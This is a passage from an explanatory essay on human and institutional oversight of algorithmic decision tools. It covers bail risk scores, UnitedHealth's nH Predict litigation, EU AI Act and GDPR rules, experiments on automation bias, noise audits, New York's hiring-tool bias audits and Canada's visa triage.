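A judge has dismissed several of the claims but let two contract claims continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017, along with its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, but not the source code. The order also cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted both at the same time, the increase does not show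 how much the algorithm contributed.

No court has yet ruled on whether the algorithm replaced the doctors' judgement. The same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), from 1 September, let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

### What the judge should have to answer for

The students in the 2000 experiment and NaviHealth's case managers both expected someone to check their work. The students were accountable for being right, so they had a reason to look at the gauges. According to the former employees, the case managers were accountable for matching the prediction, which discouraged them from looking beyond it. A court that wants the students' result should tell its judges in advance that it will ask what they checked and why they decided as they did. It should not ask how often they agreed with the tool or wait for a crime before asking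 questions.

It also matters which decisions the reviewer reads. If a senior judge reviews only overrides, other judges can easily avoid questions by following the tool's score. Reviewing equal numbers of overrides and agreements only partly solves this. If a judge overrides the tool 200 times a year and agrees with it 800 times, reviewing 50 of each would give every override a 25 per cent chance of scrutiny and every agreement about a 6 per cent chance. A random sample of 100 from the whole year would give every decision a 10 per cent chance, whatever the tool recommended and however the case turned out.

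Random sampling also selects the cases of people the judge jailed, which otherwise attract little attention. The reviewer can at least ask whether the reasons for jailing them were good. Since a judge can give plausible reasons for a poor decision, the court would still need to check those reasons against pooled results.

The senior judge faces the same pressures. If she approves a release that the tool advised against and the man commits a crime, her name is in the file too. She would do better to read the case and form a view before she sees the score or the first judge's decision.

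## Human oversight of single decisions and oversight by institutions

*Human oversight* is human judgement applied when a system produces a particular output, as when a judge considers a risk score in a bail case. In *institutional oversight*, a body such as a city council reviews whether and how an agency may use a system, both before and after the agency adopts it. A senior judge who rereads a sample of bail cases may find that her colleagues use the risk score badly, but she usually has no say in whether the court has a score at all.

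Most laws on AI in public decisions rely on human oversight. Green argues that people cannot do what these laws expect of them and that legislators should rely mainly on institutional oversight instead. The evidence partly supports him. People oversee AI badly in many experiments, though not always because they trust it too much.

### What the law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. A tool like the Public Safety Assessment would very likely count as high-risk if a European court used it. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that build such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the design must let the overseer understand what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation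 bias, interpret an output, disregard or reverse it, and shut the system down. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to trained and competent staff with enough authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera to a database, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

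The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. According to Bauer, they make clear that a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot in practice overturn its output.

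Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator will find this ability hard to verify. The regulator can see that a hospital appointed an overseer and sent her on a course, but neither shows that she would notice a wrong output. Fairness is even harder to verify. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 14 requires the overseer to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs. Even if a hiring system satisfied its maker's statistical definition of fairness, the overseer would still have to apply EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. If people disagree about what the fair outcome was, they will also disagree about whether automation bias led the overseer away from it.

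Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The scope of this right depends heavily on the word "solely". In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, after a bank had refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an official's signature probably does not make a decision human if the official nearly always follows the score. The GDPR does not govern bail, though Green notes that a separate EU directive on criminal law enforcement has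 similar restrictions.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it. The Act allows most such decisions as long as the person affected can find out about the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

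The United States has no general equivalent. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver. These requirements do not bind a county court. Some states have rules for their own agencies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as building frameworks from measures such as impact assessments and human review.

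### Green's case against human oversight

Green collected 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what each one emphasises. They consist of 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment in American criminal justice and child welfare.

| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
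| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can comply by adding someone who approves everything |
| Stress that a person has discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

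The counts are weak evidence of how common each approach is. All ten of the American risk-assessment documents are in the group that stresses discretion, and Green included them because the tools were controversial. The SCHUFA ruling, which came after his survey, has weakened his objection to laws about "solely" automated decisions, at least in the EU, but his objections to the other approaches still stand.

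Green also concludes from these objections that human oversight policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that the COMPAS risk tool was unreliable and threatened due process, yet allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they had discretion over how much weight to give it. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the ground that he would have received the same one without the score. Green thinks this is a contradiction, because if scores may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they may, the court's worries about the tool still apply.

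This criticism is a little unfair to the court. A score, like a character reference, can be one of several considerations and tip some close cases without determining any sentence by itself. But Green's underlying complaint is right. The court was worried about the tool's quality, and telling judges to use their discretion does not improve the tool. He argues that an agency that would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

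Green also thinks that these policies move blame downwards, onto the operators whom Elish compared to a car's crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and his commander. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and Green argues that the chief and the vendors should have answered for its use in the first place. An agency can also take credit for an algorithm while avoiding responsibility for it. Austria's employment service described the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it said the output was only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

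These examples show officials using human oversight as an excuse. But Green does not compare agencies that are legally required to have oversight with agencies that aren't, so the examples don't show that the first group adopts more bad systems. Without the requirement, Detroit might have bought the same system and had nobody check the matches.

### Experiments on human oversight

Green's argument depends on people being poor overseers, and some of his evidence comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, in which members of the public made predictions with an algorithm's help. The advice made their predictions more accurate, but they typically misjudged when and how far to depart from it, and they showed racial bias in how they used it. Later experiments by Green, Chen and others, using simulated bail and sentencing decisions, suggest that seeing a risk score made judges, law students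 and laypeople give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. A judge who would have thought about whether a defendant might lose his job may think about it less after seeing a risk score, and counting her overrides would not reveal this change.

Online volunteers have less training than judges and less reason to care, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums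 or repaid more.

About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had recommendations from a "fair" model that didn't use either, which made it less accurate (accuracy in the lending task fell from 92 per cent to about 85). The researchers warned people in the generic group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

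The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because German and Italian professionals preferred applicants of their own nationality. They could override the fair model's advice to suit those preferences.

In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in only 55 per cent of cases, which does not suggest blind trust in machines. Choosing between the two applicants by coin toss would have matched the advice about half the time. An early account by EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy design team, described the overseers as having largely ignored the advice. Ignoring a biased tool does not remove bias from the decision if the person has biases of her own.

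The payment scheme may also have encouraged discrimination, because the professionals earned money for picking good performers and the generic model predicted performance better. This incentive may be realistic, since participants said in follow-up interviews that they put the company's interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse tool

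An overseer has less reason to check a tool that is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, works out the consequences in a simple model. Suppose a recruiter thinks checking an application is worth the effort only when the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. She checks when the tool's advice leaves her 80 per cent sure about a candidate, but not when a better tool leaves her 95 per cent sure, and about one in twenty of those unchecked decisions is wrong. Checking always reveals the truth in the model, so she can make better decisions with the worse tool.

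He tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job, based on data about people whose mathematical ability an international survey had measured. He randomly assigned the recruiters to a near-perfect tool, a good one, a weaker one or none, told them how accurate their tool was, and let them practise with feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table adds his estimates of each tool's effect to the results of recruiters who worked without one.

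| Tool | Tool's accuracy alone | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Good | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent much longer on each application, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also concludes that they made better decisions than recruiters with the good tool, but this is less certain. The share of correct decisions differed by only about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the difference is of borderline significance on a finer scale that accounts for recruiters' confidence. The results show more clearly that the better tool's ten extra points of accuracy did not improve recruiters' decisions.

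Recruiters with the good tool would have been right about 85 per cent of the time if they had followed it blindly, but they were right only 74 per cent of the time. The paper's title suggests that they trusted the tool too much. They did pay less attention than their colleagues, but they still rejected about a quarter of its advice, which on balance did more harm than good. The model's assumption that checking reveals the truth fails here, since recruiters without a tool were wrong more than a quarter of the time. More experienced recruiters did better with the weaker tool but worse with the near-perfect one, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves whether or not it helped.

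### Trusting too much and too little

There is also clear evidence of people trusting AI too much. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and the researchers attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. Green mentions London police officers who believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were.

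Judges often override algorithms rather than defer to them. In the city that Angelova and her colleagues studied, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of them did worse than the algorithm as a result. Their oversight failed too, because oversight only helps if the overseer corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 15 of them are wrong. The table compares four imaginary overseers.

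| Overseer | Wrong recommendations she corrects | Correct recommendations she rejects | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Judges well | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Spots the same errors but trusts herself too much | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 3 | 17 | 29 |

The overseer who trusts herself too much catches as many errors as the one who judges well, and could give an impressive account of each catch, but the agency would still do better without her. The random overseer does worst of all, yet she might satisfy a regulator. Green notes that British and European guidance both treat constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, which gives an agency a reason to want some overrides whether or not they are good.

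A more accurate tool makes the overseer's job harder. If only 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong, someone who rejects 4 correct ones has to catch all 5 errors to reduce the total number of mistakes. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that organisations automate a task because machines do it better than people, and then ask the same people to check the machines.

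An overseer only has to be right more often than not when she disagrees with the tool, though, not better than it overall. This is possible if she knows something relevant that the tool doesn't. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed when scores were wrong, and radiologists in some hospitals can dismiss an AI's false alarms. So Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. A more defensible claim is that they often fail, and that nobody can tell in advance where they will succeed. Green's proposal needs only this weaker claim, because he asks agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

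### What an overseer needs

An overseer can do her job only if she has the information to spot an error, time to look for it, the competence to recognise it, the authority to act, and no reason to fear punishment for acting. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act mention training, competence and authority. They do not set a minimum time per case or forbid employers from setting targets for agreement with the system, like the one NaviHealth set for its case managers.

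Authority is the easiest to grant, and the bail judge already has it. The judges in the city Angelova studied also had it, so authority alone is not enough.

Useful information is harder to provide, partly because explanations do not seem to work. Many policies call for the system to explain its output, but Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and some in which they made people trust wrong advice more. In another experiment, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. Spatola cites a more hopeful analysis from Stanford, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have some incentive to check. The list of nine factors behind a bail score might meet the first condition, since the judge can compare it with the defendant's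 record in a minute, but she can't tell from the list whether the factors deserve their weights.

Time matters because busy offices usually give up scrutiny first. Spatola argues that deadlines and productivity targets make it rational for officials to accept outputs routinely, especially if they face worse consequences for questioning an output than for letting an error through. Competence can also decline with use. In Spatola's research, people who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time and later missed even obvious errors. According to Green, training helps with some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and neither do explicit instructions to verify the system.

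One of the more promising measures is having people record their own judgement before they see the output. The judge would read the police report, hear the lawyers and write down "release" or "jail". The clerk would show her the score only after that, and she could then change her mind. Green cites two studies, one of them his own with Chen, in which this kind of prompt improved how people worked with an algorithm. A person who has already committed to an answer has to notice when the tool's answer differs, so she cannot adopt it without thinking. The court would also have a record of her first view, the recommendation and the final decision, which would show how much the score changes her decisions and whether those changes are improvements.

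The measure takes time, and it mainly addresses too much trust in the AI. A judge who has written down "jail" because of an out-of-state address may become more attached to that view, and the judges in Angelova's city were already too attached to theirs. Before choosing a remedy, a court should therefore find out whether its judges tend to trust the AI too much or their own views too much.

Other measures have less evidence behind them. Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines on when to override and data on their own performance and biases. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had asked for such guidelines. Spatola suggests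 testing whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. A court could do this by including scores it knows are wrong in a set of practice cases, but it should not do so in the cases of real defendants.

### Approval before use

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must publish a report justifying the use. The agency must show in the report that the use does not cross a "red line", which would make it unjust however accurate the algorithm was. Green considers police use of facial recognition to cross such a line. The agency must then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given its test results, its openness and the stakes.

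Under Green's scheme, people can leave most of a decision to the algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In all other cases, they should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. Bail needs considerable discretion because a judge has to weigh liberty against safety, so even an excellent risk score would have to pass such a test. Green suggests testing the system first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who will use it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm differently for Black and white defendants.

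In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until they approve it. Green models this on an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018, which requires city departments to report on how they would use a surveillance technology, discuss the report at an open meeting and get the council's consent. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must respond to public comments.

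This would expose choices that a judge handling one case at a time may never notice, such as a change to the tool's threshold. A council that had approved a threshold of 50 per cent could demand an explanation if it were changed to 20 per cent.

However, approval bodies have their own weaknesses. They can be slow, and delay harms people if the existing decisions are bad. In the city Angelova studied, where the algorithm alone would have done better than the judges, a two-year review would have kept the worse system in place for longer. Approval bodies can also be captured, since the agency that wants the tool writes the report and may get its figures from the company that sells it. They can also be ill-informed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS at length and, if Green is right, still relied on a safeguard that doesn't work. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money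 bail for far more defendants than judges were granting it to. Legislators may have wanted a change that large, or they may not have known how large it was.

Delay is a manageable problem because a body approves a tool once, not case by case, and can permit a limited trial, like the one in Dane County, while it gathers evidence. Capture and ignorance are risks for an individual overseer too. Her employer chose the tool and can discipline her, and she sees too few outcomes to learn how often it fails. A council can at least hear from defence lawyers and independent statisticians, and its decisions are public, so opponents can use its written report to challenge its mistakes.

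The worry that a well-informed majority will approve something unjust is harder to answer. People awaiting trial are few and unpopular, and a council may decide that jailing more of them is worth it. Green complains that the draft AI Act permitted most of the uses that a coalition of 62 civil society groups had wanted to ban, but elected politicians were involved in that decision too. His red lines would protect small, unpopular groups only if someone other than the majority, such as a court, can enforce them.

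A council cannot replace the judge, because it will not hear the facts of each case, such as that a defendant's cousin has left the state. Green does not suggest removing people from such decisions. He wants an agency to prove that people can provide effective oversight before it cites them as a safeguard. Elected council members will rarely be able to judge that proof, so they need someone independent of both the agency and the vendor to check it.

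## Audit of decisions, systems and organisations

An *audit* is a systematic check against stated criteria by someone other than the people or organisations under review. A council that wants to know whether judges catch a bail tool's mistakes can ask an auditor to examine the judges' decisions, the tool, or the court that uses it. A good result for one is little evidence of how the others would do. A tool can predict well even where judges misuse it, and a court with good policies may not have noticed that somebody changed the tool's threshold.

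| What the auditor checks | Records needed | Who might check | What a finding can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The recommendation, decision, reason and outcome in each case | A senior judge or a panel from outside the court | Training, guidance, and which overrides need a second opinion |
| The system | Versions, thresholds, test data, and results for different groups | A statistician with access to the tool | The formula, the threshold, or whether the court keeps the tool |
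| The organisation | Policies, contracts, complaints, and evidence of what staff do | A state comptroller or an inspector | Budgets, procedures, and who is in charge of the tool |

System records are hard to keep because an agency may be unable to prove which version of a tool produced a given score. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a remedy for agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The model would run in a sealed part of a computer's processor, which would sign a record linking the application, the model, the scoring guide and the output. An auditor could then confirm which model and guide the agency used, without applicants learning enough about either to game them. Bicakci stresses that the record would not show that the evaluation was fair or correct. In a bail court, a similar record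 could reveal an unannounced change to the threshold.

### Two hundred bail decisions

Suppose four judges in a county each decide 50 bail cases, which the clerk assigns at random. The clerk logs the AI tool's recommendation, the judge's decision and reason, and whether a released defendant later misses court or is arrested. A panel of three retired judges then reads all 200 files and agrees on what it would have done in each case, without seeing the recommendation, the decision or the outcome. The numbers are invented.

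| Tool recommended | Judge decided | Cases | Missed court or arrested | Panel would have decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 126 | 19 (15%) | 8 (6%) |
| Release | Jail | 14 | Unknown | 9 (64%) |
| Jail | Release | 26 | 8 (31%) | 7 (27%) |
| Jail | Jail | 34 | Unknown | 16 (47%) |

The judges overrode the tool in 40 of 200 cases (20 per cent). They released 26 people for whom the tool had recommended jail, and eight of them (31 per cent) got into trouble, compared with 15 per cent of those released in line with the tool's recommendation. The higher rate does not by itself show that the judges chose badly, because the tool had recommended jail for these 26 people based on their higher predicted risk. If their average predicted risk was 40 per cent, about ten would have been expected to get into trouble. The actual result was slightly better, but a difference of two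 could easily be luck.

The county also cannot use outcomes to assess the decisions about the 48 people in jail, so it needs the panel. If we count a decision as an error when the panel would have decided otherwise, the judges made errors in 16 of their 40 overrides (40 per cent) and 24 of their 160 agreements (15 per cent). An auditor who read only the overrides to save time, because errors are more than twice as common there, would miss 24 of the 40 errors.

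She would also get the wrong idea about individual judges.

| Judge | Overrides | Errors among overrides | Errors among agreements | All errors | Tool's errors that the judge corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (4%) | 0 of 2 | 13 of 48 (27%) | 13 (26%) | 2 of 15 |
| B | 9 (18%) | 3 of 9 | 5 of 41 (12%) | 8 (16%) | 6 of 11 |
| C | 11 (22%) | 4 of 11 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 8 (16%) | 7 of 11 |
| D | 18 (36%) | 9 of 18 | 2 of 32 (6%) | 11 (22%) | 9 of 11 |

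Judge A has a perfect record on overrides but the most errors overall. She followed 13 of the 15 recommendations that the panel thought were wrong, and in 41 of her 48 agreements the only reason she gave was "per assessment". An audit of overrides cannot detect this kind of rubber-stamping, because a judge who rubber-stamps rarely overrides the tool. Judge D, by contrast, corrected nine of the tool's errors but introduced nine of his own, so the county would have had the same number of errors if he had followed the tool every time.

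Judge A made 13 errors in 50 cases and Judge B made eight in 50, a difference that may be due to chance. But Judge A corrected 2 of 15 bad recommendations while Judge B corrected 9 of 11, and chance almost certainly doesn't explain a difference that large.

How often the panel disagreed with an override also varied with the reason given. Eighteen of the overrides cited a fact that the tool did not have, such as a place in a treatment programme, and the panel disagreed with only three of these. It disagreed with six of the eight that cited an out-of-state address.

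The log is also evidence of a fault in the tool. The panel disagreed with 35 of the tool's 60 recommendations to jail but only 13 of its 140 recommendations to release. More training for judges will not fix that. The most likely explanation is that the county set the threshold too low.

All this assumes the panel is right, but retired judges may share the mistakes that Angelova and her colleagues found among serving ones. The county should treat the panel's view as one measure and compare that view with outcomes wherever they are available.

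### Noise audits

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the *noise audit* in *Noise* (2021). Several people from the same organisation separately judge the same cases, and an auditor measures the noise, meaning how much their judgments differ. The auditor can do this without knowing the right answer to any case. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same policy to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

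In a study published in 1981, 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The judges were unanimous about whether to imprison the offender in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years.

The three authors divide this noise into two parts. *Level noise* is the variation in how severe judges are on average, and *pattern noise* is the variation in how they respond to particular kinds of case, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on fraud. Measured as standard deviations, the parts combine as squares:

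(system noise)² = (level noise)² + (pattern noise)²

In the sentencing study, each part had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and the two combined had one of about 3.4. Ranking judges by severity, or telling the harsh ones to be more lenient, would therefore have left half of the variance in place.

The county's log can't separate noise from luck in the same way, because each judge heard different cases. The county could separate them by sending the same 20 old files to all four judges. It could also attach the tool's recommendation to only some of the copies, to see whether the tool makes the judges' decisions more alike.

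A noise audit cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes. If all four judges overestimate the danger of an out-of-state address, they will agree and the audit results will look good. Paper files also leave out the defendant's face and manner, which may account for some of the noise in a real courtroom. Judges who know they are taking part in an exercise may also be more careful than usual.

### Who pays the auditor and what the auditor can see

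An organisation's own staff conduct an *internal* audit, and an outside firm it hires conducts a *commissioned* audit. An *independent* auditor, such as a comptroller, journalist or academic, has no contract with the organisation. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors treat this contractual relationship as the most important difference. Auditors whom the organisation employs or hires can see a great deal, but it influences what they examine and what they may publish. Outsiders can investigate whatever they choose but usually have to work without the organisation's help.

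Outsiders can still learn a lot from outputs alone. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county, and compared them with later arrests without seeing the formula. The maker of COMPAS disputed ProPublica's charge of racial bias, and because the data are public, scholars can still argue about which measure of fairness was right. ProPublica could obtain the scores because a public agency held them, but such a request can't be used to get a private employer's scores. Raji and her co-authors therefore want the law to give vetted outsiders access. They also want a board to accredit auditors, and a national system for reporting harms so that auditors know where to look.

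The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Fairness is also harder to measure than pollution, which probably leaves an auditor of AI more room to please a client.

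### Audits that certify paperwork

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audit can spread without anyone's work getting better. An auditor cannot watch everything an organisation does, so she examines its system of internal controls. The organisation responds by building controls that are easy to examine, such as forms, logs and sign-offs. She certifies the controls, and the public takes her certificate as assurance about the work, which nobody has inspected.

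Power described two ways audit can go wrong. In one, the organisation sets up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In the other, audit makes the work worse because people start doing whatever the auditor can count.

An auditor who checked only whether every decision had a written reason would pass Judge A, because "per assessment" counts as a written reason. Counting her overrides instead would not help, because she could reject a few recommendations at random.

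One reply to Power is that auditors can examine the work itself. The retired judges reread the files, and the auditors in Gujarat took readings at the chimney, after which the air got cleaner. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' face-analysis products and published their high error rates for darker-skinned women. In 2019, Raji and Buolamwini reported that they had retested the products and found that those error rates had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not named had error rates of 22.5 and 31.4 per cent for the same group. Nobody had measured those two earlier, so the comparison only suggests that publishing the results led to the improvement.

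A second reply is that dull paperwork often makes a real inspection possible later. The reporters who investigated NaviHealth could describe its targets for case managers because the company had written them down.

The two replies do not refute Power's criticism, but they suggest that it applies most to audits of organisations, where the auditor mainly reads policies, and least to audits that re-examine a sample of decisions. Re-examining decisions takes longer. At 20 minutes a file, the three retired judges would each spend about 67 hours on the log before any discussion.

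### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results online and notify applicants.

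The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of a group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on the result.

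Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which came from 31 organisations. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Most of the ratios may be unreliable, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, 60 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, it advanced 40 of 160 women, and the ratio is 0.5. If it advanced them all, the ratio is 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like these and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

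Some auditors used made-up data. At least one generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and such scores reveal nothing about the tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit based on data from few or none of its own applicants, and readers usually cannot tell.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of the 500 use software to handle job applications. Many of the rest may be obeying the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that decides its recruiters merely consider the score needs no audit, and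 outsiders cannot tell whether it decided honestly. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer can therefore avoid an audit by claiming that its recruiters use their own judgement, even though auditing their decisions is the best way to check that claim.

Enforcement was weak at first, though fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. In a December 2025 report, the comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective, and the department accepted most of the report's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York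 City* (2026) describes a department that now has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, and it advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

The comptroller audited the organisation that was supposed to check the audits, and that organisation had neither chosen nor paid him. He has since looked at how the city governs its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to disclose the AI tools they use, so an auditor has no easy way to check a tool that an agency does not disclose.

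The law may have changed behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using automated tools. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because those employers went back to recruiters, whose decisions the law does not require anyone to audit.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications from abroad into tiers by complexity. The algorithm also finds some applicants eligible automatically, but only an officer can refuse an application. Federal rules required the department to complete and publish an assessment of the system's likely impact, which was rated "moderate".

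*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares this assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a long answer, and 41 about safeguards. In its answers, the department describes bias tests, audit trails, change logs and an override log, and repeatedly notes that much of this material is not public. Readers can therefore learn that the department records overrides, but not how many there are. The assessment also gives little detail about which facts the system uses or how an application's tier affects what happens to it.

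The department also published a separate review by Canada's National Research Council, which gives more detail about the method. It identifies the model as a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. The reviewers supported retraining the model every three months and suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

According to the assessment, officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, since officers cannot defer to a score they never see. But it also makes it hard for them to notice if the triage is wrong. To find such errors, someone would have to compare how similar applications fare in different tiers, and outsiders cannot do that without the unpublished records.

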